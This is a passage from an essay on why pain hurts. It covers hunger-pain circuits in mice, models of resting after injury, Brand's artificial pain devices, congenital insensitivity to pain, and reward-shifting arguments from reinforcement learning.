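Relief also changes how we should understand Leknes and Tracey's claim, because an animal that lost interest in everything would have no reason to look for shade, lick a wound or shift its weight off a broken leg. Seymour, Crook and Chen propose that injury makes an animal less sensitive to rewards in general but makes it try harder to find relief. They also expect it to explore less, give more weight to the effort an action takes and avoid more things that resemble past punishments. On this view, less interest in food is only part of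 a wider change in what the animal pursues.

### Hunger against pain

An animal that rests until its wound has healed may starve. In 2018 Amber Alhadeff and colleagues reported that hunger reduces how mice respond to inflammatory pain, the lasting pain of swollen or irritated tissue, but leaves their reactions to sudden pain unchanged. This makes sense because sudden pain signals new damage, which a hungry animal still needs to avoid, while lasting pain mostly encourages rest when a starving animal needs to look for food.

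Alhadeff and colleagues traced the effect to AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that are active when an animal needs food. These cells connect to many parts of the brain, but the connections that reduced inflammatory pain ran to the parabrachial nucleus, a region of the brainstem. *Pain Perception and Modulation* describes this region as the main gateway through which danger signals reach higher areas, including the amygdala and the reward system. AgRP neurons release a chemical called neuropeptide Y there. Activating this connection alone blocked the response to inflammatory pain as effectively as hunger or a painkiller did. Balduzzi's simulated body learned something similar when food was scarce.

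Other experiments complicate the explanation. In one set, mice showed less inflammatory pain both after a 24-hour fast and after they had eaten again. If hunger were the only cause, the pain should have returned once they ate. The two effects seem to have different mechanisms, because opioids and cannabis-like chemicals in the brain were involved only in the effect of fasting. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found that both going without food and activating AgRP neurons reduce the inflammation itself, so a hungry mouse may be in less pain partly because its paw is less swollen.

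Pain also suppresses eating. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) found that some parabrachial neurons in mice respond to painful stimuli and connect to the lateral hypothalamus. Activating these neurons made the mice eat less often and work less for food. They are separate from the parabrachial neurons that carry danger signals to the amygdala, so pain's effects on appetite and fear may be partly independent.

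Fear can also affect appetite through its own pathways in the brain. Pauli, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Parabrachial Ntsr1 neurons modulate food intake and anxiety*, stimulated a different group of parabrachial cells, which respond to unpleasant events, and the mice ate less and became more anxious. Miralpeix, Eraso‐Pichot and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*, found that activating POMC neurons, hypothalamic cells that help control feeding, made food-deprived mice eat less during a threat they had learned to fear. The brain evidently has several ways to make an animal stop eating when something more urgent comes up, as Fields's model implies.

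Hunger also affects rewards selectively. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, found that AgRP neurons increase dopamine responses to food and reduce dopamine responses to other rewards. Pain and hunger may each strengthen the rewards that would meet the current need and weaken the rest.

### Less pleasure or less seeking

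Nearly all of this evidence is about what animals do. A mouse in pain might leave its food because the food no longer tastes good. Or it might like the taste as much as ever but want the food less, or find it harder to walk over. Since wanting and liking can vary separately, we can't tell which of these has happened from how much an animal eats or works, or from its dopamine response.

The results of Phua and colleagues fit a loss of wanting slightly better. The mice mainly ate less often, whereas if the food had tasted worse, one might expect them to begin meals as usual and stop early. This is only a hint, since a mouse may also avoid starting a meal it remembers as disappointing. A more direct test would be to put sugar on the tongue of a rat in lasting pain and record whether it licks its lips as much as usual, because the rat wouldn't have to walk anywhere or decide anything.

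Leknes and Tracey's argument about protection gives a stronger reason for pain to reduce the seeking of rewards than to reduce the pleasure in them. A resting animal is equally safe whether or not it would have enjoyed the food it left alone. Reducing pleasure could even do harm, because pleasure helps animals learn what is worth having. If a food worth 10 seemed worth only 5 during an injury, the animal would learn to expect less from it and might keep avoiding it after healing. Reducing only the animal's desire for the food would avoid this mistake.

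The brain might avoid the problem by learning separate values for when it is injured and when it is healthy, as it seems to do for hunger. Reduced pleasure would also have the advantage of making an animal stop eating once it had begun. But these are arguments about what would be useful, and Seymour, Crook and Chen acknowledge that few experiments have tested whether behaviour after an injury helps animals survive. The benefits of that behaviour should also depend on the animal. A long rest makes more sense for an animal that can go without food, or has companions to feed and guard it, than for a solitary one that must eat every few hours.

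### Deciding whether an injury has healed

Rest protects an animal only while it is injured, so the brain needs some way to tell when to stop resting. *Homeostasis after injury* (Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour, 2026) models this problem with a simulated patient who doesn't know whether an injury is still there. The patient can return to activity, rest, wait, or test the injury, for example by putting weight on a leg. Activity is worth +100 if the patient is healthy and −400 if injured. Rest is worth −100 to a healthy patient, who has other things to do, and +100 to an injured one.

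If the patient thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of still being injured, activity is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 400 = −150 on average, while rest is worth −50 + 50 = 0. Without more information, rest is the better choice whenever the chance of injury is above two in seven, or about 29 per cent. A patient who is probably healthy should therefore often rest, because acting too soon does much more harm than resting too long.

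Testing the injury carries a penalty of 4 if the injury is still there and none if it has healed. At a 50 per cent chance of injury, the average penalty is 2, which is well worth accepting for a better decision. Mahajan and colleagues use this to explain why people bend a sore back or press on a bruise even though it hurts.

Making the test more painful, by raising its penalty from 4 to 16, led simulated patients who had already recovered to prefer waiting, which carried almost no penalty but gave much less information. Across 1,000 simulated episodes, patients went on believing for longer that they were injured and more often ended up resting when they could have been active. Patients who began by overestimating the chance of injury were also slow to discover that they had recovered.

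Mahajan and colleagues treat lasting pain as proportional to how strongly the patient believes they are injured. This explains how pain might continue after an injury has healed, but someone with a broken wrist and a good local anaesthetic may be certain of the injury and feel no pain. Mahajan and colleagues say that it is uncertain how best to represent lasting pain, and they mention how good or bad the patient's overall prospects are as an alternative. They also chose the model's values fairly arbitrarily, haven't yet fitted it to patient data, and leave out healing during an episode.

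The model doesn't reduce the patient's pleasure. Activity is worth the full 100 to a healthy patient throughout, and the patient rests only because a mistake would be so harmful. If the model is roughly right, an animal could protect an injury by tracking how likely it is that it's injured, without enjoying anything less. Reduced pleasure would then need another explanation, such as that it helps the animal keep resting.

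### Loss of pleasure in chronic pain

Many people with chronic pain also have depression, and many enjoy everyday things less, a symptom called anhedonia. Leknes and Tracey suggested that pain, low mood and lost pleasure can keep one another going, because pain reduces enjoyment, which lowers mood, and low mood can make pain worse. Someone who no longer enjoys music or a good meal also misses the pain relief these would normally bring. In rats, long-term stress can eliminate the pain relief that normally follows a sweet taste.

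Unlike mice, people can describe their enjoyment, but the link between chronic pain and anhedonia doesn't show that pain reduces pleasure. Depression can come before the pain, and poor sleep, isolation, painkillers or the loss of a job might reduce enjoyment without pain directly affecting the brain's response to rewards. In 2008 Leknes and Tracey still considered the effect of chronic pain on enjoyment an open question. Following people from the time of an injury would provide better evidence, especially if their enjoyment fell after the pain began and recovered when treatment relieved the pain.

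Seymour, Crook and Chen explain how a useful response to injury could become harmful. Someone who has hurt a knee may avoid walking and so never find out that walking has stopped hurting. Reduced interest in rewards makes this worse, because a person who doesn't look forward to seeing friends has less reason to make the trip and test the knee. The researchers add that people are often able to rest for a long time, so the brain may be biased towards treating an injury as unhealed. They make an exception for patients whose damaged tissue or nerves continue to send injury signals, because in those patients the brain is correctly detecting a problem.

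If lack of information is part of the problem, clear evidence of recovery should help. Mahajan and colleagues point to sciatica, a pain that runs down the leg from an irritated nerve. Some studies have found that patients who also have muscle weakness at the start tend to recover better, even though they seem worse off. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that this is because returning strength is an unmistakable sign of healing, while pain alone is ambiguous. Physiotherapy might work partly for the same reason, by repeatedly letting people experience moving without harm. Weakness may also mark a different kind of nerve problem that heals more completely, and the sciatica studies weren't designed to separate the two explanations.

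## Whether a warning signal has to hurt

Pain can keep people resting long after an injury has healed, so a warning that informed them without hurting might seem better. Paul Brand, a surgeon at a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, tried to build one for people who could no longer feel pain. Leprosy kills nerves in the cooler parts of the body, and Brand had come to think that patients lost their fingers and feet mainly because they kept injuring them without noticing.

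### Brand's artificial pain system

In *The Gift Nobody Wants*, Brand and Yancey (1993) describe the plan as a small copy of the nervous system, with a sensor in place of the nerve endings, a wire in place of the nerve, and a device to alert the patient. Engineers at Louisiana State University made metal discs, smaller than a shirt button, whose electrical resistance changed under pressure. The team built several into a glove and a sock.

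The first warning was a sound from a device like a hearing aid, which hummed when the pressure was normal, buzzed when there was slight danger and made a piercing noise when the danger was real. But a patient turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the noise, assume it was another false alarm and carry on. The team then tried blinking lights, which patients ignored too. One of the engineers told Brand, "We'll never be able to protect these limbs unless the signal really hurts."

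The researchers therefore taped an electric coil to the patient's armpit, a warm area where leprosy usually leaves feeling intact. The coil gave a harmless but painful shock. Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed resented the shocks and treated them as punishments for breaking a rule, perhaps because they felt the shock in the armpit when the danger was to the hand.

Brand knew the project had failed when he watched Charles, one of his most conscientious volunteers, repair a motorcycle. Charles pushed hard on a wrench to loosen a rusty bolt, and the shock made him jerk back. He thought for a moment, reached under his arm and disconnected the wire. Then he forced the bolt loose and plugged the wire back in.

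The team gave up after five years and more than a million dollars. The sensors cost about $450 each and wore out within a week or two, and short circuits set off false alarms. The sensors also couldn't adjust to the state of the skin, whereas a real finger becomes much more sensitive when inflamed. Brand concluded that pain protects people because it is unpleasant and they can't switch it off.

The project supports the second part of this conclusion better than the first. The shock was unpleasant, and Charles still got around it. The painless signals came from a faulty device, and people can reasonably ignore an alarm that is often wrong. Brand's team never tested a painless warning that was reliable, or a painful one that patients couldn't disconnect, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the lack of pain.

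### Painless warnings that worked

A later device worked better without causing pain. Many people with diabetes lose feeling in their feet and develop ulcers from walking. Manchester Metropolitan University (2019) reported an 18-month trial of insoles that measured pressure under the foot and alerted the wearer when it stayed too high. The alerts reduced ulcer recurrence by 71 per cent. According to *Stepping Forward*, a review of such devices, the alerts used sound, light and vibration. In an analysis of 46 patients, those who received alerts learned to shift their weight before another alert came.

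The trial was small, and wearing the insoles was voluntary. *The efficacy of custom-made offloading devices for diabetic foot ulcer prevention*, another review, reports a reduction of 86 per cent among patients who wore the system enough. Patients who wear a device faithfully probably also take better care of their feet in other ways, which may explain some of that larger benefit.

Brand himself helped to show that information can protect patients without causing pain. After hearing him speak, a doctor in Atlanta made every diabetic patient take off their shoes and socks at each check-up so that staff could look for sores the patient hadn't felt. The clinic's amputation rate fell by half.

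These successes suggest that a warning can protect an adult without hurting. But the patients knew what an ulcer could lead to, and shifting their weight was much easier than giving up on a repair. A mouse with a cut paw doesn't know about infection. *The value of consciousness* proposes that feelings evolved to signal roughly how good or bad a state is for survival and reproduction, so that an animal can respond well without understanding why. Such an animal needs a warning that itself motivates action, though this doesn't show that the motivation must be felt.

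### People born without pain

A few people never feel pain. Brand met one, Tanya, when she was four. As a toddler she had bitten off the tip of a finger and painted with the blood. She walked on a dislocated ankle without limping and left nails in her feet. By 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. Brand also describes Jane, a Canadian student who cracked her spine trying to lift a car out of a ditch and felt nothing. She died at 20 of a urinary infection that had damaged her kidneys without any warning she could feel.

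Recent medical reports describe similar injuries. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* covers five people with mutations in the PRDM12 gene. Three had bitten off the tip of their tongue in childhood, and three had broken bones in their arms and legs. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a boy whose family discovered his condition when he was 15 months old, after hot liquid burned his face and body and he seemed to feel no pain. He was developing normally, but he later fractured his skull several times by knocking his head.

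Some forms of the condition affect much more than pain. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis (CIPA)* reports that people with one form can feel touch and pressure but not heat, hardly sweat, and often have intellectual disabilities. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* notes that nearly 20 per cent of children with this form used to die before the age of three, though survival has improved with earlier diagnosis and closer supervision. These children can't cool themselves and can die of a fever, so we can't attribute all the deaths to the lack of pain.

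These cases leave little doubt that living without pain is dangerous. They are weaker evidence that a warning has to hurt, because most of these people lack the warning as well as the pain. Jane, for example, had no painless signal of her infection that she could have ignored.

Tanya's case comes closer to testing whether a warning signal has to hurt. When she burned herself or bit a finger, she felt a tingling that wasn't unpleasant, and she rather enjoyed it, especially when the adults around her were alarmed. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* also attributes many of these children's wounds to curiosity. A neutral sensation may therefore fail to protect a small child, and can even attract one. An adult who knew what the tingling meant might have used it as the diabetic patients used their alerts.

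Some of the protection these people lack doesn't depend on felt pain. Brand had a healthy physical therapist run eight miles in socks that recorded pressure. As one part of the therapist's foot became overworked, his weight shifted to another, though he was concentrating on running and didn't notice. Brand's leprosy patients put their weight on the same spots at every step. Brand thought faint injury signals adjust a healthy runner's stride through the spinal cord and lower brain without becoming conscious. If so, some of the ulcers in numb feet come from the loss of signals that even healthy people don't feel.

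### Pain that plans cannot cancel

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that pain has to hurt because our plans are unreliable. Branwen compares a person to a company. A company that keeps losing money will go bankrupt, however good its managers' forecasts and targets looked. Bankruptcy is a slow and crude test, but managers can't argue their way out of it. Pain limits a person's plans in a similar way, because it makes damage to the body count against a plan whether or not the person thinks the damage matters.

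People can act in spite of pain. They get vaccinated, and a few have cut off a trapped hand to save their lives. Branwen argues that they have to endure the pain each time, and that if the benefit they expected never comes, the repeated pain eventually changes their minds. By contrast, Brand's patients could ignore a buzzing sound without discomfort, and Charles could avoid the shock by unplugging a wire.

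Branwen also mentions the Marsilis, a family with a mutation that partly impairs their sense of pain. They feel pain, but only briefly, and they have many scars and broken bones. This suggests that pain must last to protect people, although the Marsilis may also fail to notice some injuries.

In a Boing Boing article (2011), Richard Dawkins asks why the brain doesn't just raise a painless "little red flag" when we do something harmful. He suggests that we might be tempted to ignore the flag for the sake of pleasure, even when this makes us less likely to pass on our genes. He also suggests that clever animals may need less pain, because they can work out what is bad for them. But cleverness also helps an animal find reasons to ignore a warning, or a way to disable it, as Charles did. An animal that can't plan has fewer ways to override a painless signal.

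None of this explains why pain is so intense. McGinn, in *Pain and Unintelligent Design*, says he would be just as careful not to stub his toe if it hurt half as much, and asks what pain in the gut enables him to avoid. Branwen could reply that people would more often ignore a weaker pain because of hunger, ambition or the wish to finish a job. That is a good answer for a sprained ankle but a poor one for a kidney stone, because for most of human history the sufferer could do nothing useful about it.

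Branwen gives a good reason for a warning to have a weight that the planner can't set to zero, and also holds that this demand for action is itself the felt quality of pain. That is a form of functionalism, and the robot vacuum cleaner is a problem for it too, since an engineer could add a damage penalty that the robot's planning software couldn't edit.

### Pain as the price of control

William James argued that pains match harms because feelings affect behaviour, but this doesn't explain why a painless signal couldn't have had the same effects. In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021) point out that a self-driving car can avoid danger because its designers penalise danger in its reward function, so feelings seem unnecessary. They propose that pain is a burden that keeps other signals reliable.

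The idea comes from the biology of animal signals. A peacock's tail is a burden, and only a healthy male can sustain a large one, so a peahen can rely on it as a sign of health. Kolodny and colleagues think something similar happens inside one brain. Several subsystems, which they call actors, each promote a different plan and compete for control of the body. Each actor has a store of confidence and must use up some of it before taking control. A critic, the part of the system that evaluates results, adds to the store of an actor whose plan went well. An actor that keeps overestimating its plan eventually has too little confidence left to take control.

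Their example is someone reaching through thorns for blackberries. If reaching costs 5 and the actor behind it has a store of 12, the actor has 7 left after paying. In this account, that payment is the pain. If the berries are delicious, the critic might add 8, giving the actor 15 for next time. If they are sour, the actor stays at 7. A second disappointment would leave it with 2, too little for a third attempt.

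Kolodny and colleagues suggest that the actors are loops of nerve cells that connect the cortex with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. They predict that these loops carry a record of confidence that is separate from reward and prediction error, and that pain lowers this confidence. Finding such a record would be good evidence for the theory, because theories in which pain is only a negative reward don't predict it.

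On its own, the theory doesn't explain why someone holding a hot pot lets go so easily. Kolodny and colleagues say that the cost is the same for every actor, so the plan to drop the pot should cost as much as the plan to carry it to the stove. But the pain pushes the person towards dropping it.

The cost also doesn't have to hurt. A computer could keep its subsystems' signals honest in the same way by subtracting 5 from a stored number. Kolodny and colleagues accept that a painless mechanism might have worked as well, and suggest that once pain had evolved, there may have been no easy route to an alternative. To explain why the cost is felt, they identify the feeling with the activity involved in incurring it, but they don't try to prove that the two are the same.

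### A creature that runs on pleasure

If a warning only needs to make some options worse than others, perhaps it could just make them less pleasant. The philosopher David Pearce has imagined a future in which "gradients of well-being" guide people, so that a mistake feels less wonderful than a success but never bad. In 2005 the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella described an imaginary nervous system in which running across hot sand to reach water would feel good, because it was the right thing to do. Branwen objects that such a creature might be wrong about the water, and asks what would stop it from happily running in circles until it was crippled.

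Learning theory gives a partial answer. Suppose a creature lives forever and gets a reward of −1 whenever it steps on thorns, 0 when it rests and +1 when it eats berries. The value of a course of action is the discounted sum of its future rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, stepping on thorns forever has a value of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − …, or −10.

Now add a constant, c, to every reward. The creature gets an extra c now, γc at the next step, γ²c after that, and so on, so every value rises by

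c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, that is 2/0.1 = 20:

| What the creature does for ever | Reward per step | Value | Reward plus 2 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on thorns | −1 | −10 | 1 | 10 |
| Rests | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Eats berries | 1 | 10 | 3 | 30 |

Every reward is now positive, but berries still give 10 more than rest, and rest still gives 10 more than thorns. The differences between mixtures of the three are also unchanged, so the creature makes the same choices as before.

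The prediction errors also stay the same. In the formula for δ, the reward rises by 2 and both forecasts rise by 20, so the error changes by 2 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 0. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, conclude that the original problem and the shifted one are essentially the same for the agent.

This assumes that the creature's forecasts have already adjusted. Suppose instead that all its forecasts start at 0 and it always chooses the option with the highest forecast. If it first steps on thorns, the original creature gets −1, lowers its forecast for thorns and tries something else. The shifted creature gets +1, raises its forecast for thorns and keeps stepping on them, because it still expects 0 from berries. This is much like Branwen's creature running in circles. Starting every forecast at 20 solves the problem, because the first thorn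 then gives an error of 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −1, the same as for the original creature.

Real learning programs have a milder form of this trouble. In *Reward Centering* (2024), Naik, Wan and colleagues found that standard methods performed much worse when a constant was added to every reward, although the best actions stayed the same. The programs had to learn a large number shared by all their forecasts before they could detect the small differences that mattered. Subtracting the average reward removed the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), a version of this method improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested.

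Subtracting the average also makes some values negative again. If the shifted creature has been resting, its average reward is 2, so a thorn worth 1 counts as 1 − 2 = −1. People who learned to expect relief from a burning pain seemed to make a similar comparison with their recent average. So a creature that never received a negative reward might still need an internal signal that things had got worse.

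### When the creature's actions can end the task

The result holds only if the task never ends, or ends at a time the creature can't influence. Suppose each step through a maze has a reward of −1, the exit is three steps away, and the rewards stop once the creature leaves. Leaving by the shortest route is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, while wandering forever is worth −10, so the creature leaves.

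If we add 2 to each step's reward, every step is worth +1. Leaving is now worth 2.71 and wandering for ever is worth 10, so the creature stays in the maze. Adding the constant changes the creature's behaviour because taking more steps now brings more reward.

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, applies this to life and death. An agent that values death at 0 will try to end its life as soon as it can if its rewards are all negative, and to live as long as possible if they are all positive. To cancel the effect of the constant in the maze, we would also have to raise the value of the ending by 20. Leaving would then be worth 2.71 + 0.729 × 20 = 17.29, more than the 10 for wandering, so the creature would leave as before.

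Animals' actions affect how long they live, so adding a constant to all their rewards could matter a great deal. But no animal can learn the value of death by dying and trying again, so the effect would depend on whatever value evolution had built in for death, or on how the animal's brain represented a future that stopped.

### Whether the shifted creature suffers

In the endless task, the two creatures behave the same way and learn the same things. If valence is reward, the original creature suffers on the thorns but the shifted one never suffers, because even a thorn gives it +1. The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, whom Tomasik quotes, finds this hard to believe. He thinks an injured robot with shifted rewards would still be in pain, because it would still yell for help. A functionalist would agree, because thorns still cause a state with the same role.

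If valence is the prediction error, the constant makes no difference. An unexpected thorn produces the same negative error in both creatures, and a fully expected one produces an error of 0 in both. Daswani and Leike call reward "pleasure" and the prediction error "happiness", and don't address whether an agent consciously feels either. They tested their definition of happiness on Rutledge's data from gambling games. The happiness ratings had an average correlation of 0.56 with the prediction error and 0.59 with accumulated reward. The two couldn't be distinguished in this data because people expected to win about nothing, which makes the error close to the reward.

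A fully expected shock still hurts, which favours the reward theory of pain over the prediction-error theory. But the reward theory needs some independent way to decide where zero is, because adding the same constant to every reward in an endless task doesn't change which behaviour is best. One scientist could describe an animal's rewards as −1, 0 and 1, and another could describe them as 1, 2 and 3. Both would correctly predict everything the animal did, but on the reward theory they would disagree about whether it ever suffered.

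Tomasik considers setting the zero point between pain and pleasure where an agent would be indifferent between having an experience and having none. This has some appeal, since people in severe pain often want to be unconscious. But he doubts that the difference between pain and pleasure can depend on whether an agent can affect how long it lives, because he would still feel both if he knew exactly when he would die.

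The structure of the brain may help determine where zero lies. Nerve cells can't fire at a negative rate, and the amygdala has different cells for good and bad events. In a brain like that, changing a thorn's value from −1 to +1 might mean replacing activity in one group of cells with activity in another. This physical change could alter how the thorn felt, even if the animal behaved exactly as before.
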